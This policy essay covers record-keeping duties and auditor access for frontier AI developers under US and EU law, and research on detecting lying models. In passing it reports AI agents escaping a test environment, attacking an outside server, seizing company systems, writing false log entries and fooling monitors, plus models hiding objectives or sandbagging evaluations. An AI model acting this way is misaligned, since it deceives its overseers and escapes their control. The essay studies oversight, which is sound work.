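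A statute can protect developers as well. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control powers to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that in practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. He objects that officials improvised with powers not designed for AI, and that Anthropic got no due process. Under a standing law, a developer would know in advance what it must show and to whom, and officials might have enough evidence to impose a narrower restriction.

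### The case against writing it into statute

Technical details written into a statute go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Keith reports that Utah state representative Doug Fiefia told a panel, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He was arguing against a proposed three-year ban on state laws, but the remark also applies to a detailed federal statute that Congress may not revisit for a decade.

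The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold could become outdated because the Under Secretary may raise it above 10^26 operations but not lower it. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take 5 × 10^25 in two years. It would be just as dangerous but would no longer count as a frontier model. The Under Secretary must take account of more efficient algorithms, but efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, which only Congress could do. The drafters presumably wanted to reassure smaller companies that an agency could not extend the law to them. Congress could meet that concern by allowing reductions while keeping the revenue and spending thresholds for the main duties.

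This objection is sound for thresholds and test methods, but much weaker against the duty to keep records and open them to auditors. The 1970 grant clause was written in the time of paper ledgers, and an auditor can apply it just as well to a database.

A fixed list also encourages companies to do the minimum. Bullock cites xAI, which complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safeguards in cursory, general terms. The law gives officials no realistic way to demand as much detail as xAI's competitors provide. Brundage and colleagues fear that audits could likewise turn into a "checkbox exercise".

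If the list moved from a statute into a regulation, companies could still do the minimum, but an agency could raise that minimum once it saw how they responded. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set the "minimum quality" of frameworks, and the July bill requires minimum standards for them. Open-ended access helps more, because a developer can prepare answers to a list of twelve questions more easily than it can prepare for an auditor who may follow a suspicious entry into any relevant record.

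Early laws may also favour the companies that helped shape them. Rebecca Kern, a policy reporter, says in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI influenced the New York and Illinois bills before they passed, and that a federal bill on the same model would therefore meet less resistance from industry. Established companies already have lawyers and safety teams, so they can comply with a new duty more easily than newcomers can.

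The thresholds address much of this objection. Akerman estimates that the Illinois act reaches perhaps a dozen companies. A developer that barely qualifies as large under the federal bill has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and three yearly audits at $3 million each would cost less than 1 percent of that. Not all large companies welcomed the Illinois bill. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, asked legislators to vote against it.

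The standards may also favor incumbents in a less obvious way. The federal bill calls for developers to incorporate "widely-accepted" industry practices into their frameworks, and in a new field those are mostly the practices of the leading companies. An agency might be just as open to their influence, and fewer people follow a rulemaking than a vote in Congress. The objection is therefore a reason to avoid setting detailed requirements early, whether in statute, regulation or agreement. It hardly applies to a plain duty to keep relevant records and let an auditor read them.

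The last argument is that agencies learn faster than legislatures. They can hire specialists and revise a rule without waiting for a majority in both chambers. Bullock argues this by comparing the June draft with the Illinois act, which gives no state agency explicit power to write rules. Without such rules, he expects auditors to compete to cause their paying clients the least trouble. He thinks federal rules on licensing and conflicts of interest could prevent this, because the Commerce Department can draw on decades of federal experience running complicated programmes.

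Whether an agency learns depends on its staff, budget and leadership. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have run the system, while the July bill gives the new Under Secretary no comparable fund. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments alone have enough expertise and agility. They propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would write the standards, and the government would give final approval. A statute would presumably still have to give those standards legal force.

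CCIA told Illinois legislators that the state had no infrastructure, standards or qualified evaluators for the audits it was about to require. It recommended that Illinois have its agencies study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had done. Akerman calls the concern substantial and is unsure whether there will be enough auditors by 2028.

Developers can store their logs before anyone has agreed on how to audit them, so the lack of an agreed method is a good reason to delay audits but not record-keeping. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, criticises the FRONTIER Act on this point, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. The duty to keep records should therefore start when the law takes effect, and audits can follow later.

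### A statute for the duty and rules for the detail

Because most of these objections concern detail, drafters often put the duty, the right of access and the penalty in the statute and leave formats and methods to an agency. Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act follows this plan. It would require the Under Secretary to issue three sets of rules within 180 days of enactment, covering the minimum content of frameworks, the licensing and oversight of IVOs, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The Under Secretary would have to publish draft rules and consider public comments before adopting them, and review the framework rules at least once a year. The bill would also allow, but not require, rules on the format of reports and on how developers justify redactions.

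The division leaves a gap that would affect most covered companies. Section 3 requires minimum standards for the assessments that IVOs carry out, but gives no comparable power over the yearly compliance audit. The bill relies on "generally accepted" practices and "demonstrated competence" for that audit, the same kind of wording that Bullock found too vague in Illinois. Large developers below the very large tier would not face anything stricter.

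The next Congress may change the balance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, and Kern thinks they could push for stronger safeguards than the current bill contains. Trahan's November outline would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, giving them the enforcement power Bullock wanted. It would also create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.

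The European Union divides the rules in a similar way, but the most detailed layer is voluntary. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. An annex lists the minimum contents, and the Commission can amend it without a new act, though the European Parliament or the member governments may object. Much of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

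The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary. Under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, a developer may rely on the Code to show compliance until formal European standards are ready. A developer that does not sign must show compliance by other means that the Commission finds adequate. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the act's duties still applied to both. This is an advantage over the White House accord, which is not backed by law. However, the Commission has to judge each non-signatory's methods separately, which takes more work than checking every developer against one binding rule.

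### Sorting the details

Some matters fit a statute better than others, and the FRONTIER Act does not always put them in the best place.

| Matter | Where the FRONTIER Act puts it | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Retention period | Statute, usually five years | Minimum in statute; rules may lengthen it |
| Types of record | Statute, which names mainly reports and their supporting materials | Broad categories in statute; detailed list in rules |
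| Audit method | Rules for IVOs; general practice for compliance auditors | Rules or approved standards for both |
| Frequency | Statute: yearly audits, and IVO reports at least every six months | Longest interval in statute; rules may require earlier audits |
| Report formats | Optional rules | Rules |

The minimum retention period belongs in the statute. An agency can replace a poor test method the next year, but if it cuts the retention period from five years to six months, companies may delete records that no later rule can bring back. A developer under investigation would also have a reason to lobby for such a cut. Lengthening the period carries less risk, so an agency can safely decide that some records need ten years. Because storing the logs of thousands of agents costs money, the statute could allow a shorter period for routine logs that no alert or incident has flagged, as long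 as that period is longer than the gap between audits.

The types of record developers must keep need to be defined in both statute and regulation. The statute can name categories that are likely to last, such as records of training, testing, incidents and release decisions, and expressly let the agency specify what each must contain. Listing file formats or particular tools in the statute would make it outdated, while requiring only "relevant records" would leave developers guessing and give careless ones an excuse. The agency's express power matters as much as the categories because, after *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

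Audit methods belong almost entirely in regulations or government-approved standards. A test that gives useful results on one generation of models may be worthless on the next, and legislators have no special skill in judging which tests are useful. The statute should still specify who may write the methods, or the developer and its auditor will choose them together.

The statute should set a maximum time between audits, as GAO proposed for grantees. The FRONTIER Act does this for IVOs, but its compliance audit is yearly for every company, however quickly that company's systems change. A rule could require an extra audit after a serious incident or a major new model, and the yearly limit would ensure that no developer escaped audit because its regulator was too busy or too friendly to require one.

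Any division of this kind can fail if the agency is late. The AI Act required the European Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the Code appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before developers' duties began. Under the FRONTIER Act, a slow agency would delay the IVO assessments. A record-keeping duty should not depend on the agency's timetable. The statute could require developers to keep every existing record in the named categories until the detailed rules take effect. Companies would then have a reason to want the rules finished, because the rules would probably let them delete some of those records.

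## Which training and deployment records must be kept

An order to keep existing records does not help an auditor who needs a record the developer never made. A full record-keeping duty specifies when a company must make a record, what goes into it, who vouches for it, how long the company must keep it, and how an outsider could tell if someone had changed it. The American laws and bills of 2026 specify some of these things for auditors' reports, but very few of them for the training and deployment records that auditors need to examine.

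### From trigger to signature

When a developer tests a new model for hacking ability, the best trigger for a record is the start of the test, because software can detect it without human judgement. A duty to record "significant" results would work less well, because an employee would first have to decide whether a result was significant, perhaps a week before a planned release. Other equally clear triggers are the start of a training run, a change to its configuration, the first use of a model by staff, and an alert from a monitoring system.

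The record of a test should let someone who wasn't involved repeat it. It should include the fingerprint of the model version, the test's code and settings, the safeguards in force, every result including failed runs, and the time of each action. OpenAI's transcripts lacked these times, so METR had to estimate when things happened.

Someone then has to vouch for the record. The employee who ran the test can sign to confirm that the results are complete, and the manager who approves a release can sign the decision, so that an auditor knows whom to ask. Agents' logs grow too fast for anyone to sign line by line, but the logging software can add a digital signature, and a named employee can answer for any gaps.

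The American audit provisions require signatures only at the end of the process and do not require anyone at the developer to sign the underlying records. Under the act passed by the Illinois General Assembly, the lead auditor signs the audit report. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the responsible officer of an IVO must also certify that an assessment is accurate and omits nothing material.

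### How to detect a changed record

Keeping a record for five years is of little use if an employee can edit it undetected during that time. Access controls make this harder, but the people who run them usually work for the developer. A hash chain lets an outsider detect changes without trusting those people.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, like the ones that identify model versions. In a chain, the software computes each new fingerprint from the new record and the previous fingerprint together:

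fingerprint of record n = H(fingerprint of record n − 1, record n)

Here H is the hash function. In a toy version simple enough to check by hand, a developer logs the number of security alerts each day, and H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the day's alerts, and takes the remainder after division by 997. The chain starts from an arbitrary value of 100.

| Day | Alerts logged | Fingerprint | Alerts after tampering | Recomputed fingerprint |
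|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 121 | 12 | 121 |
| 2 | 40 | 800 | 4 | 764 |
| 3 | 5 | 877 | 5 | 758 |

If an employee changes 40 alerts to 4 on day 2, the fingerprint for day 3 also changes, even though nobody touched that day's record. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 758, which does not match the stored 877. With this toy function, a forger could add 997 to any day's count without changing the fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different record with the same fingerprint.

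The employee could still recompute the whole chain and replace every stored fingerprint. To prevent this, the developer can send the latest fingerprint to an auditor or regulator each day. The recipient learns nothing about the records from the 32-byte fingerprint, but can later use it to prove what the chain looked like on that date. A year of daily fingerprints is less than 12 kilobytes.

A hash chain cannot show that a record was true when it was written. It would have preserved the false entries that some of OpenAI's agents put in their transcripts in July. The logging software therefore has to run where the agents cannot access it. A chain also cannot reveal events that were never logged, so an auditor needs a separate source to compare it with. If the compute accounts show that 2,000 chips ran a test for nine hours and the chain contains no test for that day, the auditor can ask the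 developer to explain the discrepancy.

The FRONTIER Act does not require any protection against tampering, and neither do the retention clauses in the state laws.

### What the American texts make developers keep

| Law or bill | What the developer must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill), large developers | Unredacted compliance audit report | While the developer has a frontier model deployed, plus five years |
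| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | Unredacted IVO reports and the materials supporting them | Five years after the assessment |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), all frontier developers | Information redacted from published documents | Five years after publication |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unredacted audit report | While a frontier model is deployed, plus five years |
| Illinois SB 315, California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as amended | Information redacted from published documents | Five years |
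| RAISE Act as first signed (since repealed) | Safety protocol and its revisions; details and results of safety tests | While the model is deployed, plus five years |

None of the texts now in force or before Congress imposes a general duty on developers to keep training and deployment records. The FRONTIER Act comes closest with its clause on supporting materials. That clause plainly covers a log that the IVO relies on for its report, but probably not one that the IVO never opened. It also does not help if the developer deleted a log before the IVO asked for it.

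The clause also doesn't cover the compliance audit, for which the developer only has to keep the report. Both Illinois and the federal bill let the developer bar the auditor from copying or keeping materials. The evidence for a finding can therefore disappear after the auditor leaves, and the next year's auditor may be unable to check the finding.

The retention period for audit reports is also oddly drafted. The bill counts it from the time when "a frontier model of such developer" is no longer deployed. Read literally, that covers any of the developer's frontier models, so a company that always has one on the market could never discard an audit report. Because "deploy" means making a model available to others, it is also unclear how the period would run for a company that used its models only internally. Long retention may achieve little in Illinois anyway. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence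 Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

The clause on redacted information covers even less. It requires a developer to keep for five years any information it redacted from a public document. It does not cover facts the developer never put in the document, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to leave them out.

New York briefly had a better rule. Under the New York State Senate's *RAISE Act* (2025), a large developer had to record its safety tests and their results, when reasonably possible, in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The governor signed that version on 19 December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement, the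 New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the whole article and brought the law close to California's. Of the record-keeping rules, it kept only the five-year clause on redacted information, and it lists no penalty for breaching that clause.

Even the original rule covered only tests, not training runs, agents' everyday logs or release decisions. Its duties applied before a developer deployed a model, and it didn't count development or evaluation as deployment. OpenAI's research prototype was being evaluated when it attacked Hugging Face, so the rule might not have covered the records of that evaluation. The rule also required only enough detail to repeat a test, not a full account of what happened in it. A developer could have kept ExploitGym's tasks, settings and scores but deleted the transcripts that showed how agents left the test environment.

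### A right to see records that need not exist

In Illinois an auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the federal bill adds access to records, staff and systems. Neither text requires the developer to create these materials in the first place. The old grant clause required recipients both to keep records and to give access to them, but the AI texts carry over mainly the access duty.

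Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will review every alert about an escaping agent within a day. The auditor asks for the alerts and the times at which staff opened them, but the system overwrites both every month. She can check only the last 30 days and must rely on the developer's word for the other eleven months. The report must describe the information she reviewed, so a careful auditor will mention the gap. But neither text specifies whether a company with no evidence has "substantially complied", and an auditor who wants to keep the client may decide that it has.

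Poor records can spare a company from reporting incidents. Under both texts, the 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. A developer with detailed logs will learn such facts sooner and more often than one with almost none. A record-keeping duty would remove this advantage of keeping poor records.

The state laws give companies little reason to change how they keep records before the audits begin. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists steps for developers to prepare for the act, including finding an auditor and building a system to detect and report incidents, but it does not list preserving training or deployment records. A developer could promise in its own framework to keep such records, but could later amend it.

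Even if the federal bill passed, a state might be able to close the gap by requiring developers to keep logs. The bill would preempt state law on disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, and a plain duty to keep logs does not clearly fall under any of these. But a developer would argue that keeping logs for auditors is part of auditing, and a court might agree.

Training data has even less protection. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of it, which at least gives them a reason to know what they used. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office named AB 2013 among the laws the June draft would preempt.

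### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires both documentation and logs for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but only documentation for general-purpose models as such. Once the high-risk rules take effect, the provider of such a system will have to draw up technical documentation before putting it on the market (Article 11) and keep that documentation for ten years afterwards (Article 18). The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (Article 12). The provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise (Article 19).

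A frontier developer that supplies only a model does not have these logging duties. If a recruitment company builds and sells a ranking tool based on the model, the tool needs logs and the recruitment company is responsible for them. The developer would have the same duties if it sold such a tool. The logging rules would not normally cover logs of the developer's own training runs or of agents it uses internally.

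Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a model's developer to document at least the items in Annex XI, including the model's architecture and size, its training methods and main design choices, the origin and filtering of its data, the computing power and time used to train it, and its energy use. For models that pose systemic risk, the developer must also describe in detail how it evaluated them, what it found, and any red-teaming.

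Article 53 sets no retention period, but Article 54 requires developers established outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the European market. An American developer that sells in Europe can therefore face a binding ten-year retention period even if it has not signed the voluntary Code of Practice.

Signatories to the Code accept additional record-keeping duties. Under its transparency chapter, they must keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. The safety and security chapter also requires them to keep descriptions of evaluations and safeguards for ten years. They must keep documents about serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later.

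These rules go well beyond the American ones, but they mostly require developers to describe their records rather than keep them. A developer could state that training took 3 × 10^26 operations, as Annex XI requires, and then delete the job records behind the figure. An auditor could check whether the total was plausible for the number of chips and the running time, but could not recalculate it from the original records. The Code partly makes up for this by having signatories keep track of the main decisions in their risk assessments, so they can show the AI Office how they made those decisions.

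### Cost and security

Storing text is cheap for a large frontier developer. Suppose it runs 50,000 agent sessions a day, each with a transcript of a million words, or about 6 megabytes. The transcripts would total 300 gigabytes a day, or roughly 110 terabytes a year. At $20 per terabyte per month, a full year's transcripts would cost about $26,000 a year to keep.

Model weights take up more storage. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, so a thousand checkpoints would cost $480,000 a year at the same price. Few would interest an auditor. The developer could keep the versions that it tested, used or released, and only the fingerprints of the rest.

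Analysing records costs far more than storing them. METR, for example, used $400,000 worth of model time on a single incident. But that expense arises only when someone investigates, and well-organised records reduce it. Cost is therefore a reason to limit what auditors must read, but little reason to delete records early.

Security is a more serious objection. Each stored checkpoint is another copy of the model that could be stolen, and logs of hacking tests can contain working attacks and stolen passwords. An archive holding several years of this material would attract criminals and foreign intelligence services. It would also have to be protected from the developer's own AI agents. In July, OpenAI's agents gained control of some of the company's systems.

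A statute can reduce the danger by leaving the records with the developer and having it send outsiders only cryptographic fingerprints of them. It can also let the developer encrypt old records, store them offline and remove live passwords, as long as the log notes each change. Some risk will remain, which is a good reason to keep few copies of model weights. It is not a good reason to avoid keeping text records, because a developer that cannot protect those can hardly claim to protect the model that produced them.

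### Personal data and the ChatGPT logs

Usage logs contain what people tell a chatbot about their health, marriages and legal troubles, so an unlimited duty to keep them can threaten users' privacy. For example, the New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they feared that it was deleting evidence. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all the ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete.

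OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. The order stopped this for free and paid consumer accounts and for much of the business use of its models. OpenAI said the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with a zero-retention agreement. The company objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

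In October 2025 Wang ended OpenAI's general duty to save new logs, effective 26 September. OpenAI still had to hold the logs it had already saved and keep saving those from accounts the publishers had flagged. The dispute then turned to how many conversations OpenAI must hand over. The publishers had wanted 120 million, and OpenAI had proposed a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI later tried to produce only the conversations in the sample that matched search terms, but in November Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

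The order was so broad partly because it came during a lawsuit, before anyone knew which chats would matter. A legislature can write a narrower duty in advance. An audit of catastrophic risk also needs far fewer private conversations than a copyright case about what millions of users copied.

Sampling works well for measuring how often something happens, but badly for finding rare events. If a safeguard fails once in every thousand conversations, a random sample of a million will measure the failure rate to within about 6 percent. But if 40 conversations among many millions belong to one attempt to plan a biological attack, a random sample of 1 percent has only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them.

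Under a tiered rule, the developer would keep every conversation that its monitors flagged, hold a small random sample of the rest until the next audit, and delete the others on its normal schedule. The auditor could use the sample to check what the monitors had missed. Logs of agents working inside the company contain much less about the public and more about loss of control. The developer should keep all of these logs until an auditor has had a chance to look, since METR found that monitors at one company were easy to trick.

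People can still be identified from a sample after their names are removed, because they describe themselves in what they write. In 2006 reporters identified a woman from search queries that AOL had released without names. Auditors should therefore read the sample on the developer's systems and take away only counts and short extracts.

An American law that requires developers to keep a sample of chats could conflict with European users' right to have their data erased. EU data protection law lets a company refuse to erase personal data that EU law or a member state's law requires it to keep, but that exception does not cover a duty under an American statute. The American law should therefore let developers leave these users' chats out of the sample or delete them on request.

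A developer can delete a conversation without breaking the hash chain if the chain holds only the conversation's fingerprint and the text is stored separately. The fingerprint stays after the text is deleted, so an auditor can still verify the chain. To stop anyone from guessing a short message by trying likely sentences, the software mixes a random number into each fingerprint and deletes that number with the text. The developer should also log each deletion and the reason for it.

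### One incident, five deletion dates

Suppose that on 3 March 2028 an agent escapes from a test and reaches a stranger's server, and no monitor detects it. The developer deletes session logs after 30 days. It releases the model on 1 June 2028, a reviewer completes a report on 15 November 2028, and the developer withdraws the model on 1 June 2031. The table shows the earliest date the developer could delete each record, assuming that "deployed" refers to this model. It includes the federal bill and the repealed New York rule for comparison.

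| Record | Rule | Earliest deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the escape | Company's own schedule | 2 April 2028 |
| Materials supporting an IVO's report | FRONTIER Act | 15 November 2033 |
| Unredacted audit report | Illinois SB 315 | 1 June 2036 |
| Details and results of the test | RAISE Act as first signed | 1 June 2036 |
| Documentation of the model | EU Code of Practice | 1 June 2038 |

The log is gone more than seven months before the reviewer finishes. The Illinois audit report is kept for over seven years, although its author could not have learned of the escape from the log. If the developer had to keep internal agents' logs for 18 months, it would keep this one until 3 September 2029, and the auditor could still read it even if a yearly audit ran several months late. Once she found the escape, the log would become an incident record, to be kept for five years from the date of her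 report, until 15 November 2033.

If she missed it, the developer could delete the log in September 2029, and an investigator who learned of the escape in 2030 would have only the test's settings, its scores and the fingerprints. A longer retention period would reduce that risk, and the storage cost of a few tens of thousands of dollars a year is a weak reason to refuse it. The main reason to stop at 18 months is the security of the archive.

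## What an auditor must be able to see

An auditor needs access to more than a developer's logs and other records. A right of access can cover documents, staff, systems, the model itself, its training data, computing power and time.

When a developer promises in its framework to test each new model for hacking ability before staff may use it, each kind of access lets an auditor check something different. Documents show her how the developer planned the test and what the model scored. Staff can explain why the test report is dated after the first internal use. With access to the company's systems, she can set off a monitoring alert and see who responds, and with access to the model, she can repeat the test. The training data would show whether the developer had taught the model to fail those particular tasks, which would make it look safer than it is. Her computing power and time limit how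 much of this she can finish.

### Four classes of information

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) divides a reviewer's possible sources into four classes. It covers reviews that a company commissions voluntarily, but the classes suit a compulsory audit just as well, and Gomez and colleagues use them for internal audit.

| Class | What it describes | Examples | Confidentiality |
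|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the company intends to govern itself | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements by managers | Public to medium |
| Procedural | How it turns those intentions into processes | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails | Low to medium |
| Operational | How people carry out the processes | Staff interviews, team messages, walkthroughs of a task | Low to high |
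| Technical | What the models and the infrastructure do | Test results, system logs, monitoring dashboards, model weights | High, except for models open to any customer |

The promise to test for hacking ability shows how the classes differ. Under the board minutes (structural), the head of safety can hold back an untested model. The written procedure (procedural) requires a test report before anyone gets access, and every model has an approval email. In an interview (operational), an engineer mentions that teams often start using a model on a Friday and file the form the following week. The access logs (technical) show that 14 people used the newest model nine days before its test. A reviewer who saw only the minutes, the procedure and the emails would pass this company.

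Real companies have also had good documentation but poor practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Boeing's 737 MAX programme had documented procedures, but auditors who looked at the work itself found that people systematically failed to follow them.

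Documents can still be enough for a narrow question. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, METR reviewed how the company had tested whether someone could retrain the model to be dangerously capable. METR based its recommendations on the documentation alone, without using the weights or running tests. Its conclusions covered the quality of the method, so readers had to trust OpenAI about the results.

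Homewood and colleagues let companies choose between a "minimalist" review that uses only structural sources, a more ambitious one that adds procedural sources and staff interviews, and a comprehensive one that uses all four classes of source. Deeper reviews give firmer findings but expose more secrets. Brundage and colleagues address the same trade-off by defining four levels of assurance that an audit can claim. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI generally. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon, which would mean giving auditors more non-public information and relying less on the company's own statements. At the fourth level an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet do such an audit. A law could require a particular level, so that the auditor's access had to match the confidence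 the public would place in the report, but the FRONTIER Act does not.

The four classes work less well as legal categories. Homewood and colleagues count logs among the procedural sources in their discussion, but their list of sources puts system logs under technical information, with a high confidentiality rating. If a statute opened procedural information to auditors and closed technical information, there would be a dispute over whether auditors could see the logs. The technical class also includes both a chatbot that anyone can use and the weights of an unreleased model. A drafter can tell from a record's class what the record is about, but only roughly how much harm its disclosure could do.

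Employees may hold back in interviews. Homewood and colleagues write that they may fear retaliation, want to protect their pay, doubt that anything will change, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. A whole team may keep quiet if everyone on it gains from a release. The paper's remedies include private interviews that staff trust to be anonymous, a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow, and protection for whistleblowers.

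Auditors who interview staff need access to them, and the staff need protection from retaliation for what they say. The American texts each provide one of the two. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois act bars retaliation against covered employees who report catastrophic risks or violations, and requires large developers to run anonymous reporting channels. But it entitles the auditor to "materials", which may not cover what an engineer remembers. The FRONTIER Act gives the auditor access to personnel but has no comparable protection for what they tell the auditor.

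### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Auditors can also have more or less access to the model itself. A language model passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns one long list of numbers into another, and the last list gives the probability of each possible next word. Researchers call the layers between the input and the output hidden layers, and the lists they produce activations.

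With black-box access, an auditor can send the model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each word. White-box access lets the auditor examine the hidden layers and, in its fullest form, examine the weights or retrain a copy of the model.

Suppose an auditor asks a model whether it left its test environment, and it answers "no". With black-box access, she learns only that answer. With grey-box access, she might see that the model gave "no" a probability of 52 percent and "yes" 48 percent. With white-box access, she could compare the activations from this answer with those from earlier answers she knows were lies.

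Researchers disagree about how much access to the model an audit needs. Goyal and colleagues cite some who consider black-box access the necessary minimum, some who consider it too little for a rigorous audit, and some who think it depends on the research. All three positions concern only the model, and an auditor with access to every weight still couldn't tell from them whether a manager had ignored an alert.

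### What more access to the model buys

Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. Each probe was trained to answer one question about another model. They varied how far into the model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and its size, which was their measure of computing power. They ran every combination 64 times with different random settings.

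The first question was whether a model treats two groups of people differently. The researchers trained 1,650 small models that make yes-or-no predictions, and had the probe estimate each one's fairness gap:

fairness gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

If a model approves 60 percent of one group's loan applications and 45 percent of the other's, the gap is 0.15. Seeing inside the model reduced the probe's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Using a larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10.

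Basic statistics predicts roughly this result, because the gap is a property of the model's answers. If a model approves about half of each group, comparing averages from two queries per group will typically be off by about 0.5. With fifty queries per group, the typical error falls to about 0.1. Access to the hidden layers adds little further accuracy. With 100 queries and a large probe, black-box estimates were already quite accurate.

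The second question was whether the developer was cheating by returning the model's response to a different loan application from the one the auditor sent. In the experiment, the substitute was the most similar application that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest response, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

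With black-box access, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, access to the model's raw confidence raised the score by 0.08, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer, which is closest to the input and probably keeps more information about it, added 0.05. The average score with full access was therefore about 0.69, which is modest. Using more than about 100 queries per model hardly improved the score.

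The third experiment is the closest to an audit of a frontier developer. Goyal and colleagues used four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and about 5,000 transcripts of each from Liars' Bench, a public collection. In each transcript, a user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe had to identify the lies without access to the instructions.

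Access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More data could not fully make up for a lack of access. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 it reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

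The averages hide large differences between models. The probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral from the reply text alone, so full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model on which deeper layers kept improving the result. A regulator who set an access rule after testing Gemma would have required too little access for Mistral.

Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, and the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one kind, a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. With 3,000 transcripts and full access, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, slightly worse than guessing. For these lies, the probes did best with access only to word probabilities, and their scores fell as they gained access to hidden layers. More training data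 usually lowered the scores too. The researchers suggest, but have not proven, that this happens because a probe given more information learns the peculiarities of the lies it was trained on.

The lower figure is the better guide to a real audit, because an auditor will seldom have thousands of examples already labeled as lies and will not know in advance what kind of lie to look for. That figure is still a reason to be careful about method when giving her access, since the extra information did its damage through the training.

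Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can partly replace one another, so a developer and an auditor can bargain. A company that refuses to open the hidden layers could offer more queries instead. That would be a good trade for a fairness audit, but it would be worthless to an auditor who suspects that the company is sending her false answers, because black-box probes stayed at 0.50 with any number of queries. Audits for catastrophic risk will often involve this kind of suspicion, about the company or about the model.

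Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2025 auditing game in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and set separate teams of human investigators to find it. The teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the team that could use the model only through an API, the interface open to customers' software, did not. This is the best evidence that deep access can uncover something a customer would miss, but it comes from one game with one planted objective, and the one team that failed may have been unlucky. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result does not show which of the two a law should secure first. In another comparison that Goyal and colleagues mention, lie detectors with white-box access did only slightly better than those without it.

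### What the experiments leave out

Two of the three experiments used tiny models with five inputs each, and the third used lies that researchers had prompted a model to tell. The scores are also only a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve, because a better probe might score higher with the same access. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge all of this and suggest extending their method to training data, weights, internal documents, deployment logs and the length of the audit.

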